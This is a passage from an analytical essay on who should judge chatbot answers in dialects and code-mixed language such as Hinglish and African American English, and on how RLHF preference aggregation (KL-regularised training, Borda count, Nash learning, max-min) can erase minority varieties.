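A developer recruiting Arabic-speaking judges would need to consider more than nationality. *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (2026) points out that "Saudi" covers several major varieties, including Najdi, from the centre of the country, and Hijazi, from the west. An annotator from Jeddah might mark a sentence that is natural in Riyadh as a mistake. According to *Some Dialects Are More Equal Than Others* (2026), existing Egyptian datasets contain far less Sa'idi Arabic, from the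 south, than Cairene. Ten Cairene annotators would probably agree with one another and still be poor judges of an answer for someone in Aswan.

Models can do part of the checking. *Can Dialects Be Steered Like Languages?* (2026) compared a model's scores for Arabic answers with those of two human annotators. The scores agreed best on whether the dialect was authentic, and the model also ranked the answers by formality much as the annotators did. A developer could use such a model to identify which variety an answer is in, but would have to determine separately whether the user wanted that variety.

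### Two experts on half an answer each

Suppose a chatbot answers the Hinglish question with "Background mein bahut saari apps chal rahi hain, isliye battery jaldi drain ho rahi hai" ("Lots of apps are running in the background, so the battery is draining fast"). A Hindi editor may want the Devanagari script and Hindi words for "background" and "drain". An English editor will object that most of the sentence isn't English. Each is right by the standard they know, but enforcing both standards would eliminate Hinglish.

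The harm depends on which pairs each expert sees. Suppose a company recruits experts by language, so that Hindi experts compare Hindi answers with Hinglish ones and English experts compare English answers with Hinglish ones. If both groups pick the unmixed answer 80% of the time, the reward model will score the Hinglish answer about 1.4 lower than the Hindi or English answer, even if most users in Delhi like it best.

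Nobody appears to have measured how Hindi and English editors rate Hinglish chatbot answers, so the 80% is only an illustration. Many Indian editors mix languages at home and might be more tolerant than that figure implies. But an editor asked to judge "the Hindi" has good reason to mark down "drain", even if they would use the word at home.

The problem is worse in one respect than an editor's dislike of African American English (AAE). The editor would replace AAE with standard English, which many AAE speakers also choose for written answers. The Hindi and English experts would each replace the Hinglish answer with one in their own language, and their labels can't show which of the two the user would prefer.

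### What speakers can't settle

People who speak Hinglish know what natural mixing sounds like, but they have no shared norm for writing it. "Nahi", "nahin" and "nhi" are all common spellings of the Hindi for "not". Even the script can vary within a sentence. *COMI-LINGUA* (Sheth, Beniwal and Singh, 2025), a large collection of labelled Hinglish, gives an example that begins "Kal mujhe ऑफिस जाना hai" ("Tomorrow I have to go to the office"). The English word "office" is in Devanagari, while most of the Hindi is in Latin letters. An annotator who prefers Latin letters might reject a good answer because of its script.

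There is seldom only one right way to mix two languages. For *HinGE* (2021), five annotators wrote Hinglish versions of matching English and Hindi sentences, averaging 2.5 versions per pair. The researchers had asked for at least two, so the average doesn't show how many versions come naturally, but the annotators could evidently write more than one. A judge who treats one version as the only correct one will penalise others that are just as good.

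Mixing also depends on the topic and the speaker. *A Survey of Code-switching* (2023) describes a study of 430,000 tweets by Hindi-English bilinguals, who preferred Hindi for negative feelings. A follow-up found that women swore in English more often than in Hindi. Age and place also matter. A young office worker in Mumbai probably mixes differently from a retired teacher in Lucknow, and many people in Chennai mix English with Tamil and use little Hindi.

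Speakers agree with each other much more when they describe code-mixed sentences than when they judge them. The table gives their agreement as kappa or a similar measure, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Task | Language pair | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Name the matrix language (Sheth and colleagues) | Hindi-English | 0.98 |
| Pick the sentence a bilingual produced (Sterner and Teufel) | German-English | 0.57 |
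| Score machine-written sentences one at a time (earlier work by Kuwanto and colleagues) | Hindi-English | 0.65 |
| The same | Malayalam-English | 0.41 |
| The same | Tamil-English | 0.32 |

The figures come from different statistics and materials, so small differences between them mean little. Sterner and Teufel attribute some of the disagreement to scoring sentences separately, because people use a scale differently when they can't see the alternatives. Preference labelling avoids this by showing both answers. But the sentences in each of Sterner and Teufel's pairs differed at a single point, unlike most chatbot answers, and participants knew that one had been altered.

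### Do bilingual users want a chatbot that mixes?

The best-known test is *Do Multilingual Users Prefer Chat-bots that Code-mix?* (Bawa, Khadpe and colleagues, 2020), from Microsoft Research in India. In it, 91 people from India chatted first with an English-only chatbot and then with one that mixed Hindi and English. Software couldn't yet mix the two languages well, so three trained linguists rewrote an English chatbot's replies during the conversation. One reply read "I'm here to talk jab aapko dost ki zaroorat ho" ("when you need a friend").

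On seven-point scales, participants rated the code-mixing chatbots higher on average than the English-only one for both conversational skill (5.28 versus 4.46) and resemblance to a human (5.24 versus 4.39). 53% said the mixing had improved their opinion of the chatbot, while 13% said it had lowered it. Some of the critics found the mixing informal or excessive.

This looks like the opposite of the AAE result, where about 70% of speakers chose the standard chatbot. But linguists wrote the Hinglish, which made caricature much less likely, and the conversations were small talk, where mixing is most natural. The experiment also had no Hindi-only chatbot, so some participants may simply have been glad to see Hindi.

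Everyone also used the English-only chatbot first. Bawa and colleagues chose this order because someone who has just used a mixing chatbot may find an English-only one strangely stiff. However, the mixing chatbot's novelty could then explain part of its higher ratings. The result is good evidence that many Indians accept well-written mixing in casual chat, but weaker evidence that they would choose it for advice about a phone.

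Participants used one of two chatbots that mixed Hindi and English. One mixed in every reply, and the other started in English, added a little Hindi and went back to English if the user didn't mix too. Among the 64 people who mixed languages themselves, the constant mixer scored 5.5 for human-likeness and the cautious one 5.38, with slightly less variation in its scores. Bawa and colleagues recommend the cautious approach when a developer doesn't know the user's tastes. This seems sensible, since Bawa, Choudhury and Bali had already found three groups of users with different attitudes to mixing in *User Perception of Code-Switching Dialog Systems* (2018). But a preference label on one reply can't reward a chatbot for going back to English at the right moment.

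A later experiment by Geckt and colleagues gives less reason to think that mixing is attractive in itself. They changed the language of the chatbot's whole messages. When it switched at random, enjoyment fell from 84 to 70 and participants found communication harder. No pattern of switching raised enjoyment above that of the unaltered chatbot, which already responded to the participant's language. The two experiments with Spanish-English bilinguals suggest that clumsy mixing hurts more than skilful mixing helps.

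Copying the language of the user's last message isn't a safe rule either. In *Do LLMs Speak the User's Language?*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) invented bilingual users whose earlier messages hinted at how well they knew Korean and English. These hints had little effect on the language of EXAONE 3.5's replies. When an English speaker with limited Korean sent a question built on Korean grammar, only 2% of the replies were built on English grammar.

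The researchers count the other 98% as failures, on the principle that people need explanations in their stronger language. They then asked 25 Korean-English bilinguals to select suitable replies for the invented users, and only 70.6% of the selections fit the principle. These bilinguals were guessing what somebody else would want, as paid annotators do, and a real learner of Korean might be annoyed to get a reply in English.

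People's messages to chatbots are also a poor guide to how they talk. In Curaçao and Aruba, many people use Dutch, English, Spanish and the local Creole, Papiamentu (Papiamento in Aruba). In *Beyond Bilingual*, Bush, Minnaar and colleagues (2026) recorded 42 students there, who each had two short conversations with GPT-5.5 or Llama 4 Maverick. With friends, 83% mainly spoke the Creole, but 67% named English as their language for AI. Only 13 of the 479 messages mixed languages, though students sometimes changed language between messages.

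The chatbot opened in English and replied in one language at a time, so the students had little encouragement to mix languages. They may also have learned from earlier chatbots that English works best. Those who rated themselves more familiar with AI switched less, which fits this explanation, though the sample is small. If such users voted on answers, most of their votes would be on English answers, and a developer could easily conclude that users wanted only English.

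### Whom projects have chosen as judges

Projects on Hinglish have mostly relied on bilinguals, without requiring professional expertise in either language. For *RupeeBias*, one native bilingual who regularly writes Hinglish online wrote the prompts, and two others checked that they were fluent and natural. The checkers agreed almost perfectly, probably because the prompts were carefully written and gave them little to object to. The three "expert" annotators of *COMI-LINGUA* had expertise in labelling rather than in correct usage. They were bilinguals with graduate-level education, experience of social media and programming skills, and they earned about $1.64 an hour.

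OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) describes the most prominent project to use experts in a fuller sense. IndQA tests how well models understand Indian culture, with 2,278 questions in 12 languages. OpenAI included Hinglish among them because mixing is so common in conversation. The 261 people who wrote and reviewed the questions include a Kannada dictionary editor, a Marathi newspaper editor, a Telugu screenwriter and a chess grandmaster. OpenAI requires the question writers to have native-level command of both the relevant language and English, so they should all be able to judge a whole answer, unlike the editor who can judge only half of one.

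Each IndQA question comes with an ideal answer and a list of criteria worth different numbers of points. A model checks which criteria an answer meets. If the criteria are worth five, three and two points and the answer meets the first and last, it scores 70%. The experts decide in advance what a good answer contains, which suits questions about law or food. OpenAI doesn't say whether a Hinglish question should get a Hinglish reply, or how an answer in plain Hindi would be scored.

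IndQA tests models and doesn't supply preference labels, because no expert chooses between two answers. OpenAI also kept only the questions that most of its leading models had failed, so a score is weak evidence of how a model handles an ordinary Hinglish request.

*CHAI for LLMs* (Zhang, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024) describes human preference labels for mixed language as "extremely scarce" and uses GPT-4o to label 15,190 pairs of Hinglish translations of English sentences. On pairs that three people had also judged, GPT-4o matched their majority choice 74% of the time when the prompt listed rules for good Hinglish, and 67% without them. Adding two worked examples to the rules cut the match to 57%, not far above chance. The researchers trained a reward model on GPT-4o's labels and used it to train a translation model. The training helped. When choosing among translations from this model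 and two others, human judges picked the trained model's version 42% of the time, while a Gemini judge picked it 48% of the time.

Multilingual preference data don't fill the gap for code-mixed speech. In *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, Dang, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) trained a model on preferences in 23 languages. They machine-translated about 50,000 English prompts and had a reward model rank the answers. Machine translation into Hindi is unlikely to produce the Hinglish that people in Delhi type.

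No public preference dataset appears to focus on code-mixed chatbot answers. The closest substitutes are pairs of translations, and sentences that people scored individually. General collections of chats may contain some mixed replies, but probably too few to train a reward model to recognise good Hinglish. The model's score for the Hinglish battery answer will then depend largely on what it has learned from Hindi and English separately.

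## How votes from different groups become one reward

A developer who collected labels for Hinglish, or for any other variety that judges disagree about, would still have to turn them into a single score. Suppose a chatbot can answer the battery question with the same advice in either the standard variety or the user's colloquial one. Suppose also that prescriptive experts choose the standard answer 90% of the time and everyday speakers choose it 30% of the time. The hypothetical 30% might fit Hinglish speakers in a casual chat, but it wouldn't fit AAE speakers, about 70% of whom preferred the standard chatbot in the largest experiment.

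If half of the labels come from each group, 60% of them favour the standard answer. The reward gap that best fits these labels is ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. The experts' labels alone would give a gap of 2.20. The speakers' labels alone would give −0.85, so the colloquial answer would score higher.

### From 60% of the votes to 88% of the answers

The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the chatbot still gives every answer with its original probability and grows as the probabilities change. Training then maximises

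average reward − β × KL divergence from the starting model

where β sets how much drift costs. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the optimum in a few lines. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another brings no gain, so the reward minus β × ln(new probability / starting probability) must be the same for every answer. For two answers, this gives

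output odds = starting odds × exp(gap / β)

If the chatbot is equally likely to write either version before training and β is 0.2, the odds of it writing the standard version after training are exp(0.41/0.2), or about 7.6 to 1. It therefore writes the standard version 88% of the time, although only 60% of the labels favoured it. The table gives the results for other judges and for a chatbot that writes the standard version 99% of the time before training.

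| Judges | Labels for the standard answer | Standard answers after training, from even odds | Standard answers after training, from 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 90% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| Half and half | 60% | 88% | 99.9% |
| Speakers | 30% | 1.4% | 59% |

If a model starts out equally likely to give the standard or the colloquial answer, training on either group's labels alone nearly eliminates one of them. If only speakers judge, the 30% of them who want the standard answer get it about 1% of the time. If only experts judge, the colloquial answer appears about once in 59,000 replies. AAE speakers actually gave 70% of their votes to the standard chatbot, and training on that split would give the speakers who wanted AAE an AAE answer about 1% of the time.

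Training amplifies small preferences in the same way. The 52.4% preference for typical chatbot words, which may have been a chance result, corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.1. With β at 0.1, a model that was equally likely to choose either option before training would choose the one with typical chatbot words 72% of the time afterward.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, show that the chatbot's outputs match the votes only if β is 1 and the starting odds are even. In the extreme case, which they call preference collapse, the minority's choice practically disappears. A more accurate reward model wouldn't prevent this, because the training objective causes it. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, add that with a very small β, such as 0.001,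 the optimum is effectively a single answer.

The formula describes the end point of training, but developers often stop earlier. They can also rescale the rewards, which has the same effect as changing β. The 88% therefore shows which way training pushes a model, but it is not a forecast for any particular chatbot.

Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the usual penalty with a term that rewards variety, so that the outputs match the votes. In their main test, on Llama-2-7B, this reduced a measure of the mismatch from 2.23 to 1.57. In a version of the test with β at 0.1, it reduced the mismatch from 1.53 to 1.33, but it also nearly doubled the average length of answers and made the text somewhat less predictable, which is usually a sign of lower quality.

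Matching the votes may not be what users need, either. Suppose 70% of speakers always want the colloquial answer and 30% always want the standard one. If a chatbot doesn't know who is asking, mixing the two in those proportions gives 58% of people what they want, while nearly always writing the colloquial version satisfies 69%. Amplification does the most harm when the chatbot could have found out what a user wanted, but training has left it with only one way of writing.

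### Forms the chatbot rarely writes

A chatbot's starting odds of writing a standard rather than a colloquial answer come largely from its training text, in which non-standard varieties are rare. In the last column of the table, only speakers judged and 70% of their labels favoured the colloquial answer, but the chatbot still writes the standard one 59% of the time after training. If the two answers had equal rewards, the odds would stay at 99 to 1 in favour of the standard answer. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that reducing the penalty doesn't help in this case, because training has no reward gap to amplify.

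Reinforcement learning also scores only the answers that the chatbot generates. Suppose each training step uses 128 prompts with eight answers each, and the chatbot uses a certain dialect form in one answer out of 10,000. The form will appear in about one step in ten. If the chatbot never uses the form, training cannot reward it, however people label other answers.

A Norwegian experiment shows both the limit and a way to work within it. In *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025) started with a model trained on a large amount of Norwegian text. They used 1,000 English conversations to teach it the chat format, then trained it on its own Norwegian answers, with Mistral Nemo, a model that writes poor Norwegian, as the judge. For comparison, they trained the same starting model on answers that another model had translated from English.

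Five native speakers then compared the fluency of 300 pairs of answers. The model that learned from its own answers won 79.7% of its comparisons, the one trained on translations won 60.0%, and Mistral Nemo won 10.3%. The researchers repeated the training with eight different judges and measured fluency automatically. The judges' scores ranged from 39 to 84, but the trained models all scored between 92 and 94.

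This suggests that a judge who understands a variety can help train a chatbot that writes it well, even if the judge can't write it. The chatbot had learned Norwegian in earlier training, and nearly all the candidate answers were fluent, so the judge had little opportunity to make its Norwegian worse. The judge also couldn't have taught the chatbot Norwegian it didn't know, because the judge only compared the chatbot's own answers. Likewise, a chatbot that has seen little natural AAE won't learn to write it from preference labels on its own answers, no matter who supplies them.

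The experiment also doesn't show that a judge's taste in language is harmless. It used Bokmål, one of Norway's two written standards. If the candidates had included both Bokmål and a local dialect, a judge that consistently preferred Bokmål could have eliminated the dialect, as the experts do in the worked example.

GX-Chen and colleagues suggest raising the reward for good answers that the starting model rarely produces. If the battery answers have equal rewards and start at odds of 99 to 1, with β at 0.2, a bonus of 0.92 for the colloquial one would make them equally likely. In their tests on language models and on a model that designs molecules, this method increased variety without reducing quality. But somebody has to decide which answers count as good, and the method is then meant to make all of them equally likely, whatever share of the votes each received.

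To teach the chatbot forms it never uses, a developer needs text that contains them. Native speakers would have to write much of that text, which costs more than having them choose between answers. Translated text is a poor substitute. When Samuel and colleagues trained on the translated data for a single pass before reinforcement learning, the final fluency score was 91.0, compared with 94.2 after the short English stage.

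### How much people care

An ordinary preference label records which answer a judge picked, but not how much the choice mattered. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, compare two improvements, removing an obvious spelling mistake and replacing dangerous medical advice with accurate advice. If 99% of judges pick the better answer in both cases, the Bradley-Terry formula assigns both improvements the same reward gap.

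This can lead a developer to choose the wrong chatbot. In another of their examples, model A corrects a medical error worth 100 points on one prompt, while model B improves the style on two other prompts by 0.2 points each, so model B wins two of the three votes. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method that uses only such votes can always find the best model. They assume a single set of preferences, so the problem would remain even if editors and everyday speakers agreed on everything.

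The formula treats a lopsided vote as a sign of a strong preference. That is reasonable when people choose more randomly between answers they care less about, but habitual corrections don't follow this pattern. An editor may put back a missing "is" every time without thinking it matters much.

Whitfill and Slocum instead asked five annotators how much they would pay to replace one answer with another, and collected these amounts for over 25,000 pairs. In one pair, one answer explained common data structures and the other was an error code. The annotators valued the explanation at 6.34 on the researchers' scale. In another pair, both answers explained the term "nuclear family" accurately, but one was more formal and informative. The annotators valued that difference at only 0.13.

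Annotators reported that the question made each label take about 6% to 10% longer, a modest increase. Comparing groups is harder because no money changed hands and the researchers divided each annotator's amounts by how much they varied, to keep people who name large sums from dominating. If AAE speakers cared more than editors about every choice between varieties, this adjustment could hide much of the difference.

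Groups may differ greatly in how much they care about an answer. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical chatbot for college applicants, most of whom come from well-off families. The well-off applicants would rather not read about Pell Grants, the US government's aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less. The majority gains a little, while some poorer students never learn how they could afford college. Similarly, most users might slightly prefer a colloquial answer, while a few badly need a standard one to forward to a landlord.

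### The voting rule behind the score

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but isn't in the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity. They prove that a reward model trained on such labels ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each answer by the average share of votes it wins against the other answers. The proof assumes unlimited labels, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

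The Borda count is the same as a majority vote when there are two answers, but it can give a different result when there are three. Suppose the chatbot also produces a stiff, very formal answer, and 60 speakers and 40 experts compare all three. The speakers like the colloquial answer best and the stiff one least. The experts like the plain standard answer best and the colloquial one least.

| Answer | Against colloquial | Against plain standard | Against stiff | Borda count |
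|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colloquial | | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Plain standard | 40% | | 100% | 70% |
| Stiff | 40% | 0% | | 20% |

The plain standard answer gets the highest reward, although 60% of the judges prefer the colloquial one. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this as a known failure of Borda, which can pass over an option that wins every head-to-head vote. The outcome here is arguably a fair compromise, since no judge ranks the plain answer last. But it depends on including a stiff answer that no judge ranks first. If the developer leaves that answer out, the colloquial one wins by 60 to 40. A developer can therefore change the winner by changing the other candidates, without any judge changing their mind.

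Voters can also change the result of a Borda count in their favour by voting tactically. If the 60 speakers falsely claim to prefer the stiff answer to the plain one, the plain answer's count falls to 40% and the colloquial one wins. Paid annotators have little reason to do this, but an organised group of users who vote on live answers might.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the Borda ranking matches the ranking by average benefit if people's opinions vary in the same way for every answer. This condition probably fails for language varieties, because people may agree that a plain standard answer is acceptable but disagree sharply about a colloquial one. No method can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone.

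In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure how bad the result can be by its "distortion", the worst-case ratio of the highest average benefit users could have had to the average benefit they get. They assume that each answer has a value between 0 and 1 for each user, and that users choose between answers by the Bradley-Terry formula, where an answer's score is its value to that user multiplied by a number k. The larger k is, the more reliably users pick the answer they value more. (They write k as β, but it is unrelated to the penalty for drift.) They analyse one prompt at a time and assume an unlimited number of users.

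Suppose k is 5. A fifth of users value an answer in their own variety at 1 and the standard answer at 0. The others value the standard answer at 0.1 and the answer in the first group's variety at 0. Users in the first group pick their own variety 99% of the time, while the others pick the standard answer only 62% of the time because the two answers differ little in value to them. The votes split evenly overall, but the average benefit is 0.20 for the variety answer and 0.08 for the standard one. If many candidates tie in this way, a developer who sees only the votes can find the best one only by luck.

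If each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(k / 2) × (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

which is about 2.5 when k is 5. In other words, users might get only 40% of the benefit they could have had. A method called Nash learning from human feedback achieves this limit by looking for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix can beat in a vote. RLHF and DPO can do about twice as badly when k is large, and far worse if they must also stay close to the starting model. That last result relies on annotators mostly comparing answers that the starting model rarely writes, which isn't how developers usually collect labels. All these bounds describe the worst case, so they don't tell us how much the speakers of any real dialect lose.

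### Polished mistakes

So far, the two battery answers have contained the same advice. In real training data, the correct answer is often also the one in the standard variety, so a reward model can learn to reward standard grammar when annotators were choosing accuracy. Suppose the model's score is a × (correct) + b × (standard), where each bracket is 1 or 0. Suppose also that in every training pair the correct answer is standard and the wrong one is colloquial, and that annotators pick the correct one 90% of the time. Fitting the model to these labels determines only the sum a + b, which is 2.2. The values a = 1.7 and b = 0.5 fit the labels exactly as well as a = 0.5 and b = 1.7.

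A reward model may well end up closer to the second solution, because grammar is often easier to detect than a factual mistake. It would then give the bad advice, "To save power, close all your apps every hour," a score of 1.7 and the better advice, "Your battery probably worn out, so check its health in the settings," a score of 0.5. It would do this even if no annotator had ever preferred bad advice in standard English to good advice in AAE.

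Reward models do make this kind of mistake with other features of style. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example about Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment in quantum physics. A reward model scored a correct one-sentence explanation 4.48. When the researchers made the sentence wrong by replacing "superposition" with "entanglement", the model scored it 4.47. It scored a longer version of the wrong sentence 4.66.

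Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models on correct and incorrect answers in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings. When the wrong answer had the more elaborate style, Skywork-Reward, one of the leading models, chose correctly only 46.6% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. These scores are two years old, but researchers still use the test, as in *RightDiff* (2026). The test shows that reward models can confuse style with accuracy, but because it varies only length and formatting, it doesn't show how often dialect causes errors.

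Developers can reduce the confusion between accuracy and standard grammar by including some training pairs in which the correct answer is colloquial and the wrong one uses standard grammar. The labels can then show how much annotators value each quality. This requires good colloquial answers and annotators who recognise them as correct.

### Separate scores for form and content

A developer can also ask annotators to judge accuracy and language separately, and train the reward model to produce two scores. The final reward might be

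content score + w × form score

with the developer choosing w. In the worked example, the content scores are equal and the pooled votes give a form gap of 0.41. If w is 0.25, the reward gap shrinks to 0.10, and training turns even odds into 62% instead of 88%.

Setting w to zero removes the annotators' taste in language from the reward, but the chatbot still isn't neutral, because it keeps the usage it learned from its training text. The battery answers would get equal rewards, so a chatbot that started at 99 to 1 would stay there.

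Some evidence suggests that mixing criteria does harm. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a dataset in which annotators had judged some answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the harmlessness labels preferred the harmful answer 3.7% of the time, compared with 25.1% for a model trained on both kinds of label. However, the harmlessness model was no better than chance at recognising helpful answers, so a developer would still need to combine it with something else.

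This remedy requires a record of which criterion each label was based on, and existing datasets often lack one. Annotators also have to make two judgements instead of one, and they may not be able to keep them separate. An annotator who takes a missing "is" for carelessness may trust the advice less and give it a lower mark for accuracy too.

Elle's tests of reward models suggest that keeping the existing labels and adding a fixed bonus for dialect wouldn't work in every case, even if it seems cheaper. Among reward models from the research institute AI2, one built on the base version of Llama 8B scored answers 0.41 higher on average after a question in standard English, while one built on the instruction-tuned version scored them 0.19 higher after a question in African American English (AAE). Elle changed only the question, so the right bonus for an answer in dialect could vary more or less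 than these results suggest.

### A reward that depends on the user

A developer who knows which users want which answer may not need to compromise. Suppose half of users get a benefit of 1 from the standard answer and 0 from the colloquial one, and the other half the reverse. Any chatbot that treats everyone alike achieves an average benefit of 0.5, while one that gives each user the answer they prefer achieves 1.

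*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents a method for groups that can overlap, such as AAE speakers and people writing to a landlord. The method needs one comparison from each user and extends the guarantee of Nash learning to every group at once. If nearly all members of a group want the same answer, the group's distortion approaches 1, which means almost no loss. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, distortion in the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning without groups.

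Precision depends on how many people in each group provide labels. To get the same precision for a group that makes up 1% of users as for one that makes up half, the developer needs a pool of labellers 50 times as large. The developer also has to know which groups each user belongs to, both during training and when the chatbot answers. Guessing which language variety someone speaks from their messages can come close to guessing their race, and the guess can easily be wrong. Most of the students in Curaçao and Aruba wrote to a chatbot in English even though they spoke the local Creole with friends.

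A user's prompt contains some information about their variety of English, but a reward model doesn't necessarily learn to match it. The 17 models that Mire and colleagues tested scored standard English higher even after a prompt in AAE. The developer would need labels that reward a suitable reply to each kind of user.

In the worked example, speakers of the same variety want different answers, so even perfect information about varieties would leave a minority poorly served. With a reward based on speakers' labels, speakers get the standard answer 1.4% of the time, although 30% of them want it. Users could state their preference in a setting, but some will never open it, so the developer still has to choose a default.

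### Disagreement and the worst-off group

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose reward models that produce a range of scores for each answer. One version estimates the average and spread of those scores, and a wide spread suggests that hidden context affected the labels. In the data on helpfulness and harmlessness, the answers themselves explained 89% of the variation for the helpfulness labels and 77% for the harmlessness labels, but 53% for the two combined. The method had detected that the dataset mixed two criteria without being given that information.

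A developer can then train the chatbot to avoid answers that score badly under some interpretations. One of the researchers' reward models preferred the harmful answer in 32.1% of the trick prompts when they used the average score, and in 13.4% when they used the low end of the range. Its accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66.2%, two points below that of an ordinary reward model.

This caution could work against colloquial answers. Suppose everyone rates the standard battery answer 6 out of 10, while 70% of speakers rate the colloquial one 9 and the rest rate it 2. The colloquial answer has the higher average, 6.9, but a developer who trains on the low end of the range would favour the standard one. A range of scores is therefore more useful for finding answers that people disagree about than for deciding between them. The range also doesn't show who disagrees, so the developer would have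 to go back to the annotators to find out whether dialect was the cause.

Max-min aggregation instead tries to make the worst-off group as well off as possible. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, show why a small group may need this protection. They used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of annotators with different tastes and trained a single reward model on the combined labels. When the groups were the same size, the model predicted one group's choices 67% of the time and the other's 70% of the time. When one group was ten times as large, accuracy was 72% for the majority and 42% for the minority, which is worse than chance.

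Their method sorts annotators into groups by how they vote and trains a reward model for each group. At each step of training, it then improves the chatbot for the group with the lowest reward. In one test, the resulting chatbot beat the starting model 60% of the time by the minority's standards and 57.5% of the time by the majority's. The figures were 45% and 55% for a chatbot trained on a single reward with the ten-to-one mix. The majority apparently lost nothing, but the test used only 50 prompts, and GPT-4 both simulated the annotators and judged the results.

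People's wishes about language may be harder to reconcile than those in a smaller test, where the majority wanted positive film reviews and the minority wanted short ones. A review can be both, but a battery answer can't be wholly standard and wholly colloquial. In the worked example, a chatbot that always writes the standard version matches the experts' choice 90% of the time and the speakers' choice 30% of the time, an average of 60%. The max-min solution is to write each version half of the time, which raises the speakers' figure to 50% but lowers both the experts' figure and the average to 50%.

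Max-min also gives every group the same protection regardless of size, so a cluster of careless annotators could have as much influence as all AAE speakers. It also requires a common scale for comparing groups, which Bradley-Terry scores don't provide. Only the differences between scores within a group are meaningful, so the scores can't show which group is worse off.

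## The arguments over who should judge

Developers can combine votes by Borda count, Nash learning or max-min, but all these methods require a set of judges already chosen. Most reasons for choosing one group over another are versions of four arguments. Three usually support prescriptive experts: that experts are the best judges of quality, that the standard variety gives people access to schools and jobs, and that a system for everyone needs a shared norm. The fourth, that the people affected by the answers should judge them, supports everyday speakers.

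### Experts see quality best

The competence argument has two premises:

1. A preference label should record which answer is better.
2. Experts can tell which answer is better more reliably than other people can.

One problem with the first premise is that "better" often has no single meaning. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) imagine a user who feels tired and can't concentrate. One reply mentions depression, diabetes and a brain tumour, another cheerfully tells the user to see a doctor, and a third assures the user that they are healthy. An annotator's choice depends on how they rank accuracy, referral to experts and the user's peace of mind. An annotator with medical training would reject the third reply, but would still have to decide how much worry is too much. In two datasets of safety preferences, Buyl and colleagues found that annotators had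 a great deal of such latitude and often used it arbitrarily.

Defenders of expert judges can reply that setting a purpose narrows the question of who should judge. If the developer puts accuracy first, a doctor can judge medical answers better than other people. But somebody has to set the purpose first, and even an agreed purpose may be vague. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed the PRISM data and found that people who all value truthfulness define it in conflicting ways.

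The second premise is true of some faults, since trained writers notice things that other readers miss. But an expert can also hear a fault that isn't there. Flores and Rosa (2015), in *Undoing Appropriateness*, recount the case of Estela, a doctoral student of Spanish literature who grew up in Texas speaking Spanish and English. Some of her professors called her Spanish "limited". They ranked her below English speakers who had learned Spanish as a second language, although most thought her written work quite competent and they could say little about what was wrong. Flores and Rosa think the professors were reacting to her being Mexican American. That is plausible, but her speech may have had some real feature that the professors couldn't name.

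A developer can guard against such judgements by requiring experts to name the fault and by checking that they find it again when they don't know who wrote the text.

Even if both premises hold, they don't establish that experts should decide. The philosopher David Estlund calls this inference the "expert/boss fallacy". A dietician may know best what someone should eat without having any authority over what they eat. Defenders may answer that annotators don't give anyone orders, and that users can ask for another style or leave. That reply is fair for a single request, but weaker for a default that millions of people never change, or for a chatbot that a school or employer has chosen for them.

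### The standard opens schools and jobs

The access argument is about the user's prospects, and it has three premises:

1. Schools and employers reward people who use the standard variety.
2. People who didn't grow up with it learn it more easily if somebody tells them the rules.
3. A chatbot that writes the standard variety gives them what they need.

The American educator Lisa Delpit made the first two points in a 1988 article. In *Delpit on Power and Pedagogy*, she describes a "culture of power" with rules for talking, writing, dressing and interacting. Middle-class children learn these rules from their parents, while others are often marked on rules nobody has told them. One Black doctoral student was furious with a white professor who had students edit one another's essays instead of teaching the class. He said he already knew how to improvise and wanted "structure, the more formal language".

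John Honey, a British academic, argued more aggressively in *Language is Power* (1997). According to MacCabe's newspaper review, *Books*, Honey blamed linguists for encouraging teachers to give up the national standard in favour of pupils' dialects. Honey thought a pupil who knew only a dialect couldn't fully enter public intellectual life, because dialects lack the standard's large vocabulary and codified rules. MacCabe agrees that standard English has great advantages in science, philosophy and law, and that Glaswegian would need centuries of codification to match them. But he accuses Honey of attacking straw men and of never asking how a child could learn the standard while also developing their own form of the language. Crystal, reviewing an earlier pamphlet, likewise objected to how Honey represented linguists' views.

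The main challenge to the first premise concerns listeners. Many teachers now tell pupils that every variety is legitimate but that the standard is appropriate in school. Flores and Rosa argue that this idea of appropriateness presents a social ranking as a neutral fact about contexts, and wrongly assumes that speakers can control how others hear them. In one of their examples, from the linguist H. Samy Alim's research at a mostly Black high school in California, a teacher wanted to stop pupils from saying "he was, she was", which is standard. When Alim suggested that she meant "they was", she agreed, but then complained that the pupils thought "she was" was correct. She may have been confused rather than prejudiced, but pupils can't satisfy a teacher who hears mistakes in standard sentences.

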